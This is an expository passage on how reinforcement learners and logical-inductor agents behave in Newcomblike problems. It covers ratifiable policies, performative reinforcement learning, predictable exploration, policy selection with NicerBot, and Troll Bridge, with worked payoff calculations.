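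There can also be several ratifiable policies that earn very different rewards. Suppose the agent and an opponent with the same policy each choose a or b, and the agent gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, and they earn 2, 1 and about 0.67 on average, respectively. The theorem doesn't determine which of these policies a learner reaches, which may well depend on its early experience.

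An agent that stops exploring has to satisfy only a weaker condition, which Bell and colleagues call weak ratifiability. All the actions it still takes must be equally good under its policy, but the actions it has abandoned may be better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing, so an agent that stopped exploring early enough could go on one-boxing forever. Like the bandit agent that stays on the worse arm, it would lack the data that would make it switch. But it would need luck, because it could just as easily have stopped exploring while two-boxing.

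Alexander and colleagues give an example with more than one state and results from actual learners. In their Tempting Button environment, the agent sees a button in a quarter of rounds, and gains 1 by pushing it or loses 1 by leaving it alone. In the other rounds, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to test whether it would push a button if there were one, and takes 1 from the agent if so or gives it 1 if not. Always pushing averages −0.5 a round and never pushing averages +0.5. Yet whenever the agent sees a button, the reward for pushing is 2 higher than for not pushing, and pushing has no effect on later rounds, so only pushing is ratifiable.

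Alexander and colleagues trained four standard agents for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. The Q-learner averaged −0.449, and three agents based on neural networks, DQN, A2C and PPO, averaged −0.467, −0.498 and −0.242. An agent that pushes with probability q averages 0.5 − q, so these scores correspond to pushing about 95%, 97%, nearly 100% and 74% of the time. The first three agents had learned almost exactly the wrong policy, and PPO still scored well below the zero it could have earned by tossing a coin. The journal version of the paper notes that its framework includes Newcomblike decision processes as the special case in which the environment uses only what the agent would do if its latest observation had been different. The Tempting Button is an example of this special case.

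Another environment in the library penalizes randomizing itself by calling the agent's decision procedure a second time and rewarding the agent for returning the same action. If there are two actions and the agent takes its lower-rated one 1% of the time, the two calls agree in 98% of rounds. They agree 99% of the time when the agent takes its usual action, but only 1% of the time when it takes the other. A value learner would conclude that the other action is nearly worthless, although it would do equally well if it usually took that action instead. This conclusion is false but harmless, since every deterministic policy gets the same reward here and the agent loses reward only by exploring.

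### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy gives each city probability 1/2. An agent that uses epsilon-exploration with a small epsilon always gives one city a probability close to 1, so its policy cannot converge.

Suppose survival is worth 10, epsilon is 0.01 and the agent currently favours Damascus. Death almost always goes there too. The agent usually survives its rare trips to Aleppo, so it comes to favour Aleppo, and then it switches back for the same reason. It may spend half its days in each city, as the best policy does. But Death knows the agent's odds for each day, and they are always 99 to 1 in favour of one city. The agent therefore earns 10 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2 a day, while a coin toss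 would earn 5.

Softmax agents can mix more evenly. They give each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), so actions with similar Q-values get similar probabilities. With Q-values of 10 and 9, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Designers usually lower the temperature gradually, so that the agent explores widely at first and later concentrates on the best action.

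To test such agents, Bell and colleagues changed Death in Damascus so that meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, the average reward is 10 − 5a in Aleppo and 10a in Damascus. The two are equal at a = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of about 6.67. In the original problem, a softmax agent could seem to have learned something when it had not, because it mixes evenly at high temperatures anyway.

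In round n the temperature was n to the power −α, so a larger α means faster cooling. The researchers counted a run as successful if the agent valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. (An agent that always goes to Aleppo values it at 5.) They simulated 20,000 runs for each α in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 for each of the finer steps between 0.5 and 0.55. The agents reliably reached the mixed policy when cooling was slow enough, and less often when it was faster.

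The success rate has a kink at α = 0.5, which the many runs were evidently meant to confirm. Bell and colleagues say the kink appears reliably but do not explain it. One plausible reason is that the random error in an average of n rewards shrinks roughly as n to the power −0.5. If the temperature falls faster than that, chance differences between the Q-values become large relative to the temperature, and the agent commits to one city because of noise.

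Slow cooling does not always make an agent's policy converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action environment, the Repellor Problem, in which mixing evenly is the only ratifiable policy. Close to that policy, an action's reward rises steeply with its own probability, so an agent that happens to take one action slightly more often gets a higher reward for it and moves further from the even mix. They prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges under certain conditions, which a softmax agent can satisfy.

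A more natural example is loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, in which the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, against an opponent who picks each move with the same probability as the agent. An agent that mostly plays rock finds that paper does better and switches to it. Scissors then does better than paper, and once the agent mostly plays scissors, rock does better. In five simulated runs with softmax and five with epsilon fixed at 0.01, the agents kept changing their policy, and the epsilon-exploring agents stayed with each move for longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues believe but could not prove that neither type of agent's policy can converge here, and that with epsilon-exploration even the share of rounds spent on each move never settles.

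An agent can lose less in this game by never settling on a policy. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, as the theorem requires of an agent that converges, and it loses 3 a round on average. An agent that keeps changing which move it favours, and explores 1% of the time, loses only about 0.09 a round, because it nearly always draws whichever move it currently favours. All of that loss comes from its exploration rounds, since a deterministic agent would always draw and lose nothing.

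A similar pattern occurs in fictitious play, where each player repeatedly responds to the other's past moves. Fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and Shapley showed in 1964 that it may not converge.

### When switching back and forth helps

The fraction of rounds in which an agent takes each action may converge even if its policy never does. Bell and colleagues prove several constraints on these fractions for bandit agents whose exploration rate goes to zero. One is that two actions can both keep a positive fraction only if they give the same reward when the agent takes them deterministically. Deterministic one-boxing gives a reward of 10 in the Newcomb bandit and deterministic two-boxing gives 5, so if the fractions converge, the agent must take one of the two actions in almost every round.

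A value learner can end up one-boxing in most rounds. For example, an agent might value each action at the average of all its past rewards from that action, explore in 1% of rounds and currently favor one-boxing, which it values at about 9.9. When it explores by two-boxing, it nearly always gets 15, which may raise its estimate for two-boxing above 9.9. If it does, the agent switches to two-boxing, but the predictor now nearly always forecasts two-boxing and the agent gets 5. One such payoff is usually about enough to bring the estimate back below 9.9, and the agent returns to one-boxing. It therefore two-boxes in only about 2% of rounds and earns about 9.9 a round.

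If the agent is already two-boxing when it first tries one-boxing, the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. One-boxing then looks worthless, so the agent keeps two-boxing for 5.05 a round. Its first few rounds can therefore determine whether it earns twice that much.

The lucky agent does not contradict the theorem about ratifiable policies, because its policy keeps jumping between one-boxing and two-boxing instead of converging. Its estimate for two-boxing is also permanently wrong, because it averages payoffs of 15 from when the agent was mostly one-boxing with payoffs of 5 from when it was mostly two-boxing. The estimate therefore partly reflects what happens when two-boxing becomes the agent's policy. Under either policy, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, so a learner that estimated payoffs under its current policy more accurately and changed its odds gradually would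 drift to two-boxing.

### Performative reinforcement learning

Another group of researchers has studied the same structure since 2023 under the name performative reinforcement learning. Their subject is learners whose use changes their surroundings, such as a recommendation system that alters what its users like to watch. The environment need not contain a predictor, but the mathematics is much the same because each policy π produces its own environment, M(π), with its own rewards and transitions.

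A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, which is essentially what makes a policy ratifiable. A performatively optimal policy earns the most once the environment has responded to it. In the Newcomb bandit, two-boxing is stable and earns 5, while one-boxing is optimal and earns 10. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) notes that earlier work aimed only at stable policies, even though researchers already knew that these could fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount.

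The usual method is repeated retraining. The designer deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, finds the best policy for that environment as if it were fixed, and deploys the new policy. If the first policy is one-boxing, the opaque box is full and retraining produces two-boxing. The next box is empty, so retraining produces two-boxing again and the process stops. In Death in Damascus, if the first policy is to go to one of the two cities, every round of retraining switches the city. Repeated retraining has the same problems as a value learner, even without exploration rounds, because it also evaluates each alternative against an environment shaped by the current policy.

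Convergence proofs for repeated retraining require the environment to respond only mildly to changes in the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) argues that this condition is hard to check and fails when other agents respond abruptly, in which case there may be no single stable policy. The paper therefore studies mixtures, in which the learner draws a whole policy at random before each episode and the environment responds to that policy. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture brings about. Local stability is weaker and rules out only improvements from small changes to the policies in the mixture.

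Mandal proves that a suitable learning algorithm approaches local stability in any such environment, however abruptly the environment responds, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Global stability is harder to reach. In one of Mandal's examples, a mixture can be perfectly stable locally, but no mixture comes close to global stability. If the policy can change the transitions between states only by a limited amount, the algorithm comes within a certain distance of global stability, but learners that see only sampled episodes can't avoid some remaining gap. In a bandit, which has no transitions, the two kinds of stability coincide.

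These results make a learner more likely to reach a stable outcome, but they don't prevent it from learning the wrong policy. Mandal's definition evaluates an alternative policy without counting the response that policy would provoke. Two-boxing is therefore stable in Newcomb's problem, and an algorithm that converged to it would fully satisfy the theorem's guarantee.

### Learners that value whole policies

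A learner can avoid the wrong lesson by crediting rewards to its policy instead of its action. Suppose an agent facing the Newcomb bandit treats "always one-box" and "always two-box" as the two arms, and follows each for a while. The first averages 10 and the second 5. The agent compares only these two averages, so it chooses one-boxing.

The learner in Oesterheld's 2018 note is of this general type. It repeats actions that were followed by high rewards, and so comes to act as evidential decision theory recommends. Bell and colleagues explain that their own learners behave differently because they in effect choose a policy, by setting the probability of each action, but assign values to the actions drawn from it. In most earlier work on learning in Newcomblike problems, the learners assigned values to what they chose.

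An agent that already knows how its environment works can evaluate policies without trying them. Aryal and colleagues built such an agent using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under uncertainty that no single set of probabilities captures. An infra-Bayesian agent may consider several hypotheses possible without saying how likely each is, and it then ranks its options by how well they do under the worst one. In their Newcomb experiment the prizes are 10 and 1. A predictor of accuracy α reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The agent's average reward is

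10 × [(2α − 1)p + 1 − α] + 1 − p.

Raising p, the probability of one-boxing, changes the average reward at a rate of 20α − 11, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. The agent calculates the average reward for a range of values of p and picks the best. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, it consistently two-boxed below the threshold and one-boxed above it. According to Aryal and colleagues, the same approach finds the best policy in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game, including where that policy is randomized.

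The agent did not learn any of this. Its designers gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues state that there is nothing to be learned in this setting. The agent's caution about worst cases has no effect here either, because with only one hypothesis, the worst case is the ordinary average. The agent succeeds because it compares policies and accounts for the predictor's response. Any agent that did this with the same information would make the same choices.

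Caution does matter in Aryal and colleagues' other experiments, none of which includes a predictor that reads the policy. In one, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets two arms' chances of giving a reward in each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. In another, the arm that gives a reward more often is, in some worlds, a trap that occasionally subtracts 1,000. When 99% of worlds contained a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as an ordinary Bayesian learner given this figure, with a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian learner given a figure of 1% had a median regret of about 610. When only 1% of worlds contained a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a higher median regret, 39.6 compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian learner given the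 correct figure.

Chen and Huang offer a method for agents that must learn how the environment responds. It tries slightly different policies, compares how much each earns as a whole, and shifts towards those that earn more. In the Newcomb bandit, a policy that one-boxes 60% of the time earns 8 on average and one that one-boxes 40% of the time earns 7, so the learner moves towards one-boxing. The agent still randomizes within each policy, but it no longer learns from whether one-boxing or two-boxing earned more in individual rounds.

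Payoffs in the bandit range from 0 to 15, and the agent would need about 240 rounds with each policy before the expected difference of 1 reached twice its standard error. For the comparison to work, the predictor also has to respond to the policy the agent is currently trying. If it based its forecasts on the agent's behaviour over the past year, the agent would learn little about a policy's long-run value from a short trial, and two-boxing could look better again.

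Chen and Huang prove that their method gets close to a performatively optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, the first such result. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and the agent to visit every state often enough. It also adds a bonus for randomizing to the agent's objective, which must be large compared with the environment's response to the policy. That requirement is severe in Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends mostly on that response. With the bandit's rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, their formula gives a bonus so large that the supposedly optimal policy one-boxes only slightly more than half the time.

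The requirement is sufficient for the proof, but a learner may succeed without it. In the Newcomb bandit, the policy's average reward, 5 + 5p, rises until p = 1, so an agent that kept adjusting its policy to increase this average would reach one-boxing without any bonus. In environments with many states, it could get stuck at a local optimum. Bell and colleagues mention a related approach, in which the learner estimates expected reward as a function of the whole policy. They think it could in principle avoid the problems of value learners, but leave open how practical it would be.

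## Exploring in a way that others can predict

A value learner overlooks the predictor because it only averages its past rewards. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described an agent that makes the same mistake even though it can reason about its own program and about others' predictions of its behavior. He attributed the mistake to the way the agent explores.

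### An agent that defies its own forecasts

The agent uses a logical inductor, the market for mathematical statements that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Logical Induction*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likens each statement to a stock. The statement's price on a given day serves as its probability, while a slower process keeps proving theorems. One of these statements is "the agent takes the five on day n".

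On day n, the agent reads from the market its expected payoff if it takes the five and its expected payoff if it takes the ten. It takes the bill with the higher expected payoff unless its exploration rule applies. Under that rule, if the market gives either bill a probability below epsilon of being taken, the agent takes that bill.

This rule uses no randomness. Suppose epsilon is 0.01 and the agent prefers the ten. Whenever the price of "takes the five" is below 0.01, the agent takes the five, and traders who bought the statement profit. Whenever the price is higher, the agent takes the ten, and the sellers profit. This trading keeps the price very close to 0.01. The agent takes the five on about 1% of days, and no trader in the market can predict which days.

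The exploration is therefore effectively random to a predictor with the same computing power as the agent. But a predictor with more power can run the market up to day n, read the price and see what the agent will do.

As with the bandit agent, exploration can become rarer over time only if its total still grows without limit. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017) shows that if an agent explores with probability 2 to the power −n on day n, it can expect to explore only about once in total, so a rich enough trader can bet against a good action without ever going broke. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) explains that rare exploration also gives poor estimates, because estimating what an action would bring involves dividing by the probability of taking it. At a probability of 1%, this magnifies any error a hundredfold.

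One commenter on that post adds that other agents do most of the exploration such an agent learns from. A very large agent can simulate a smaller one facing the same choice and see how it fares. This would let the larger agent learn about a choice it faces only once.

### Rewarding the forecast

Garrabrant's example changes the payoffs of the five-and-ten problem. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* the agent's utility on day n is

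Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000,

where Aₙ is the amount the agent takes and Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) is the market's probability that it takes the five. Dividing by 1000 just keeps the result between 0 and 1. Without it, and in dollars,

payoff = amount taken + 100 × predicted probability of taking the five.

An agent that always took the five, and that the market expected to do so, would get 5 + 100 = 105 dollars. One that always took the ten would get 10. With 1% exploration the figures shift slightly:

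| What the agent usually takes | Predicted probability of the five | Payoff when it takes the five | Payoff when it takes the ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five | 0.99 | 104 | 109 | 104.05 |
| The ten | 0.01 | 6 | 11 | 10.95 |

The agent learns to take the ten. Garrabrant describes the problem as basically Newcomb's, with a predictor that has exactly the same information as the agent. Taking the ten is the only ratifiable policy, so a value learner could not settle on the five either. Unlike the value learner, the inductor agent can look up the forecast before it acts, but this does not help. Because the agent already has the forecast, it enters both expected payoffs equally, and the agent always expects 5 dollars more from taking the ten. Exploration confirms this, because the market cannot predict when the agent will explore and so makes the same forecast on those days as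 on any other.

A stronger predictor would teach the agent a different lesson. If it could compute the agent's market, it would foresee each exploration round. Exploring by taking the five would then bring 105 dollars and exploring by taking the ten would bring 10, so the agent should learn to take the five. (Garrabrant's post has it learning to take the ten here, which must be a slip, since the preceding words say that exploring into the five is rewarded.)

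Even then, a little private information can remove the benefit. In Garrabrant's next example, the agent knows the result of a fair coin toss and the powerful predictor does not. On tails the agent gets only what it takes. On heads it also gets 100 dollars times the predicted probability that it would have taken the five on tails. The best policy is to take the five on tails and the ten on heads, which averages (5 + 110)/2 = 57.50 dollars. But the agent takes the ten both times and averages 10 dollars, because tails pays no bonus and its choice on heads doesn't affect the prediction about tails. Garrabrant thinks the problem is common, although the example looks contrived, and mentions poker, where how a player plays a weak hand affects how much opponents can infer when the player has a strong one.

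### Imitators and interviewers

The same failure can stop two agents from cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each gets 2 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 dollars and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Garrabrant's agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, cooperating if it expects the agent to cooperate.

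An agent that always cooperated would earn 2 dollars a round here. Suppose the agent starts out cooperating and explores 1% of the time, and the opponent matches this by cooperating with probability 0.99. The agent earns 1.98 dollars on average when it cooperates. When it explores by defecting, the opponent can't predict this and still cooperates 99% of the time, so the agent earns 2.98 dollars on average. It learns to defect. The opponent notices and defects more and more, but to the agent this looks unrelated to its own choice. Defecting earns the agent a dollar more than cooperating at every stage, so it keeps defecting, and both players end up earning about 1 dollar a round.

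This is awkward because the agent follows evidential decision theory, which is supposed to do well against imitators. If the agent's cooperation were good evidence that the opponent would cooperate, the theory would recommend cooperating. Exploration removes that evidence because it produces defections that the opponent could not have foreseen.

In the security guard example in *Embedded Agency*, the interviewer who reads the applicant's code takes the place of the imitator, and the guard's exploratory thefts are misleading for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant see no good solution, because an agent that trusts what it learned by exploring will be wrong in cases like this one, but if it ignores what it learned, it may believe anything about the actions it avoids.

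### Announcing the exploration

If exploration misleads the agent because others don't predict it, one remedy is to make it predictable. Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author, suggested this in *Predictable Exploration* (2017). Suppose the agent in Garrabrant's example takes the five every hundredth day, on a published schedule. The market predicts this, so the agent gets 105 dollars on those days and 10 on the others. The agent now has evidence of what it would get by reliably taking the five.

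Demski saw two difficulties. First, the agent's own market also has access to the schedule, so on an ordinary day it predicts with certainty that the agent will take the ten. This brings back the problem that exploration was meant to solve. Second, the agent can dismiss the 105 dollars from scheduled days as a special case and go on undervaluing the five.

The other difficulty is that an opponent can exploit an action it foresees. If an agent announces that it will cooperate in the next round of a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish opponent has no reason to cooperate back. The agent gets nothing in such rounds and learns to defect. A follow-up comment on the post adds that an agent can never learn when to randomize by announcing its actions. In Death in Damascus, the man dies whichever city he announces, so he never learns that tossing a coin would give him an even chance of surviving.

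### Trying out policies such as NicerBot

To address exploitation, Demski proposes exploring over policies instead of actions. In principle, a policy could depend on every price in the market, which is far too much for the agent to consider. For games in which both players move at once, Demski suggests simpler policies that turn the agent's forecast of the other player into a probability of cooperating. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it forecasts for its opponent.

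With the payoffs above and a margin of one percentage point, NicerBot cooperates with probability q + 0.01 when its opponent cooperates with probability q, and the opponent earns 1.02 + q dollars on average. The opponent therefore gains by cooperating more, up to q = 0.99, where NicerBot's probability of cooperating reaches 1. At that point the opponent earns 2.01 dollars and NicerBot earns 1.98.

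The margin matters most when two NicerBots meet. Players that only copied each other could get stuck at any level of cooperation, including none. Two NicerBots each go slightly above the other's level until both always cooperate.

Under this plan, the agent plays NicerBot in some exploration rounds, in a way that others can predict. An opponent that understands the policy cooperates, so the agent finds that it earns nearly 2 dollars instead of 1 and starts to play NicerBot in ordinary rounds too.

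Demski points out that this depends on the opponent. An inductor agent with ordinary exploration would defect against NicerBot, because NicerBot is almost the same as the imitator in Garrabrant's dilemma. A very shrewd opponent would also defect, to teach the agent to be more generous. It could hold out until the agent plays what Demski calls NicerBot++, which cooperates with a much higher probability than its opponent. If the margin is 40 percentage points, for example, the opponent's best reply is to cooperate 60% of the time, which earns it $2.40 and the agent $1.20. This is a poor deal for the agent, but still better than the $1 it gets when both defect, so a learner might well accept it.

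One commenter thinks NicerBot is not exploitable in any strong sense, because it won't cooperate with a defector. This is true of the original version, which earns only a cent less per round against an opponent that always defects than it would by defecting. However, a patient opponent can exploit the learner that chooses among policies.

Another commenter sees a broader advantage in exploring over policies, because an agent can predictably choose a policy whose actions are hard to predict. For example, it could let Newcomb's predictor foresee that it will take one box, but let Death foresee only that it will toss a coin.

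### Letting an earlier market choose

The remaining difficulty is making the exploration predictable to others but not to the agent. Demski's solution is to have an earlier, weaker state of the agent's own market do the exploring. That market cannot predict exploration designed to contradict its forecasts, but anyone with more computing power can. An agent that relied on the early market for everything would be more predictable but less intelligent, so the early market only chooses a policy, and a later market supplies the information the policy uses.

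Demski set out the method more exactly in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). To decide on day n, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It runs the inductor up to a much earlier day, f(n). If f(n) is the natural logarithm of n, the market of about day 14 is in charge of the decision on day 1,000,000.
2. It asks this market how much each candidate policy would earn if the agent followed it, and picks the best one. In exploration rounds it picks a candidate at random instead.
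3. It runs the inductor up to day n and feeds the resulting prices into the chosen policy, which gives the action.

The market on day 14 may not yet trade statements about a number as large as a million, so it rates each policy for an unspecified day on which that market would make the choice. The list of candidate policies also has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, the policy with the highest rating would usually be one that the market overrated. With slower growth, traders can profit by betting against overrated favourites, and their bets correct the ratings.

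In Garrabrant's example, the early market should get the right answer. It does not have the day-n market's forecast, but it can learn that the forecast will match whatever policy it chooses. Always taking the five is then worth 105 dollars, compared with 10 for always taking the ten. The agent does better here because it chooses using the early market, which has less information than the day-n market.

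Demski's main test is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent, so the agent can work out the forecast before choosing. An agent that does this knows whether the money is already in the opaque box and takes both boxes either way. The predictor is too weak to follow the whole calculation, but it learns from experience that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

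Policy selection solves the problem if the early market is weaker than the predictor. The predictor can then reproduce the choice of policy and respond to it, so the early market assigns one-boxing the highest expected payoff. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence in one-boxing, the agent always takes one box. If it fills the box whenever one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent takes one box just over 95% of the time and, with the usual prizes, averages nearly $1,000,050.

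The trick does not work for agents that decide by searching for proofs. In the comments on *Predictable Exploration*, one commenter considers a predictor that uses a stronger logic than the agent but has less time. An agent that stopped thinking early enough could prove that one-boxing fills the box. To stop early only when it helps, the agent would have to stop while the predictor could still foresee its choice, but late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no mistakes. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that any moment meets both conditions. A logical inductor probably has such a moment, because it can learn to trust a stronger system by seeing that the system is usually right.

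### How early is early enough

The proposal depends on the choice of f(n), and Demski offers no principled way to make it. A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows why the choice matters. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it gives the agent 100 dollars if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns 45 dollars on average, but an agent that already knows the coin landed heads expects only to lose 10 dollars by paying.

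The coin can also be a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. Policy selection then pays only if the early market cannot yet compute the digit. Choosing an earlier market covers more cases, but its beliefs about everything else may be foolish. Demski accepts this trade-off and calls the method a dirty trick, though one that solves more problems than any other dirty trick known at the time. However, NicerBot is not an equilibrium, because the opponent gains by cooperating slightly less, and Demski expects the method to fail Troll Bridge, a problem in which exploring itself triggers the penalty.

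Richard Ngo asks in the comments whether an even earlier market could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replies that more layers give more protection against learning too much, but also leave more to a very naive market at the start. Soto argues that choosing the right moment in general would require already knowing which information the agent should take into account. Stuart Armstrong suggests watching for such puzzles from the beginning and deciding as soon as one appears. Demski answers that the market's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognize them.

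These objections seem logically sound, but they apply to agents that must handle every possible problem. A designer who knows roughly how powerful the predictor is can choose a market weaker than the predictor.

### Hiding the agent's own action from it

An early market also lacks information that the agent could safely use. In February 2018 Nisan, another contributor to the discussion, tried to let the agent keep the information in its late market and to hide only what that information reveals about the agent's own action.

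Nisan starts from a version of Agent Simulates Predictor in which the predictor's market is one day behind the agent's. The agent gets a million dollars times the predicted probability of one-boxing, plus 1,000 dollars if it takes both boxes. With ordinary exploration, an agent that the predictor expects to one-box values two-boxing at 1,001,000 dollars, so it switches to two-boxing. Nisan's agent uses an early market both to decide when to explore and to estimate the value of any action it is unlikely to choose. The predictor can foresee this exploration, so the estimate for two-boxing is only 1,000 dollars and the agent takes one box.

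The early estimate fails when the agent needs recent information. Suppose two-boxing pays an extra million dollars if a coin lands heads. The agent's late market has the result, but its early market does not, and the predictor gives heads even odds. The best policy is to two-box only on heads, which averages $1,000,500. Under that policy, the predictor gives one-boxing a probability of one half, so one-boxing on tails pays $500,000. The early market values two-boxing at $501,000 because it counts half of the extra million even on tails, so the agent two-boxes on tails as well. If it always did so, its average would fall to $501,000.

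Nisan's fix is to use the early market to get a separate estimate for each side of the coin, and the late market to determine which one applies. On tails, two-boxing is then worth 1,000 dollars and the agent correctly takes one box. This works as long as the coin gives no clue about what the agent does in exploration rounds. For cases where late knowledge does give such a clue, Nisan borrowed an idea from differential privacy, the study of how to release data without exposing the individuals in it. The agent would use a scrambled version of its knowledge that kept as much information as possible but was independent of its action. Nisan also stated a theorem that a suitable agent of this kind would eventually do at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action.

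Nisan then found that the theorem and the examples did not hold as written. The scrambling kept as much information as possible for someone who already knew the action, but it should have been informative without that knowledge. For example, suppose the scrambled message is "the coin matches the action", where heads goes with two-boxing and tails with one-boxing. Anyone who knows the action can work out from this message how the coin landed. But an agent about to one-box on tails would conclude that the coin would have landed heads if it had taken both boxes, and would value two-boxing at $1,001,000. Nisan added that much also depended on which facts went into the scrambling, and that including many of them was not enough.

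A replacement later that year had the agent infer the hidden state of the world from its observation, forget the observation, and only then estimate the result of each action. Nisan proved that this agent gets the highest possible payoff when the payoff depends only on the action and the hidden state. The proof doesn't cover predictors that respond to the agent's policy, and the agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

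### When several agents choose early

Demski became more doubtful about policy selection in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). Policy selection approximates updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting before it learned anything. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs. For policy selection to work, an early market would at least have to account for how bad its beliefs are, so that it could put off the choice of policy.

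Other agents make the problem worse, because an agent gains by committing first against opponents that respond to what they see. In chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver who visibly cannot swerve wins. If both drivers choose their policies early, each tries to commit before the other, and Demski describes the result as a race to make the most uninformed decision. Both have more options to consider than if they were choosing single actions, and less time to consider them. Demski concludes that agents need experience of each other to coordinate, even if that experience is only simulated. But repeated play has many equilibria, some very bad, and experience doesn't guarantee a good one.

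This is a serious problem for NicerBot, which was meant for such encounters. It matters much less in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has no stake in the outcome and is not trying to commit itself first.

### Work since 2024

Later work has mostly tried to improve the early chooser or to say when an agent would stick with its choice. *UDT1.01* (2024) addresses the problem that a young market has no prices for questions about the distant future. It proposes an inductor whose beliefs are algorithms instead of a table of prices, so that its later self can query it on new and complicated questions.

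Policy selection also commits the agent to a policy chosen by a version of itself that knew very little. Agent Simulates Predictor does not show how much this can hurt the agent because, as *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out, the problem has no later steps in which the deliberately ignorant part of the agent could benefit from becoming stronger.

Some researchers still prefer to evaluate single actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own behaviour along with everyone else's and treat their own actions as evidence about what others will do. It mentions theories that evaluate whole policies as alternatives, but evaluates single actions because this opens up new ways to cooperate and fits the way current machine-learning models make predictions. Garrabrant's imitation dilemma suggests that these agents would find little correlation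 to rely on if they learned what their actions are evidence for by exploring in ways that others could not predict.

*Coherent Care*, a more recent essay by Demski, returns to the question of what an agent that chooses early should know. An updateless agent needs a starting set of beliefs, but nobody has settled which mathematical truths these should include, and Demski considers this a real drawback of the theory. For actions that an agent never takes, the essay suggests supposing that the agent takes every action with some small probability (a "trembling hand") and considering what happens as that probability goes to zero. This is close to epsilon-exploration, and it gives the right answer only if others respond to the rare action as they would if the agent took it habitually.

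*Understanding Trust* asks whether an agent that chooses in an updateless way would want to modify itself. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that picks its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. For an agent that picks its response to each observation separately, the proof needs a further assumption, because such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, the agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red too.

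Both results assume that the environment is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour earn the same reward. A predictor that forecasts what the agent will do can satisfy this assumption. An environment violates it if it penalizes an action because the agent's exploration rule picked it, but would not penalize the same action chosen deliberately.

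## Penalties triggered by exploration itself

In Troll Bridge, a problem from agent foundations, the penalty depends on why the agent acted. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll under it can tell why the agent crosses. The troll destroys the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule. The agent gets a payoff of 0.5 for staying put, 1 for crossing safely, and 0 if the bridge falls. Unlike Nozick's predictor, which penalizes a randomizing agent in every round, the troll does not penalize deliberate crossings.

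Suppose a value learner explores in 1% of rounds and then picks either action with equal probability. Its exploration rule makes it cross in 0.5% of rounds and stay in another 0.5%. If it starts out rating crossing below 0.5, it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge falls every time. It averages 0.995 × 0.5 = 0.4975 a round. If it starts out rating crossing above 0.5, it normally crosses on purpose and averages

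0.99 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 0 = 0.9925.

Each agent's experience confirms its belief. The pessimist gets zero every time it crosses, while the optimist averages about 0.995 and can attribute the rare collapses to bad luck. Exploration here produces evidence for a false belief, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it corrects one. Exploring in 10% of rounds would lower the pessimist's average to 0.475 without teaching it anything new.

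A mild optimist can also get stuck. Suppose an agent's starting estimate for crossing is 0.6 and counts as much as one observation. There is about a 0.5% chance that its first crossing is exploratory, in which case its estimate drops to 0.3 and it permanently becomes a pessimist.

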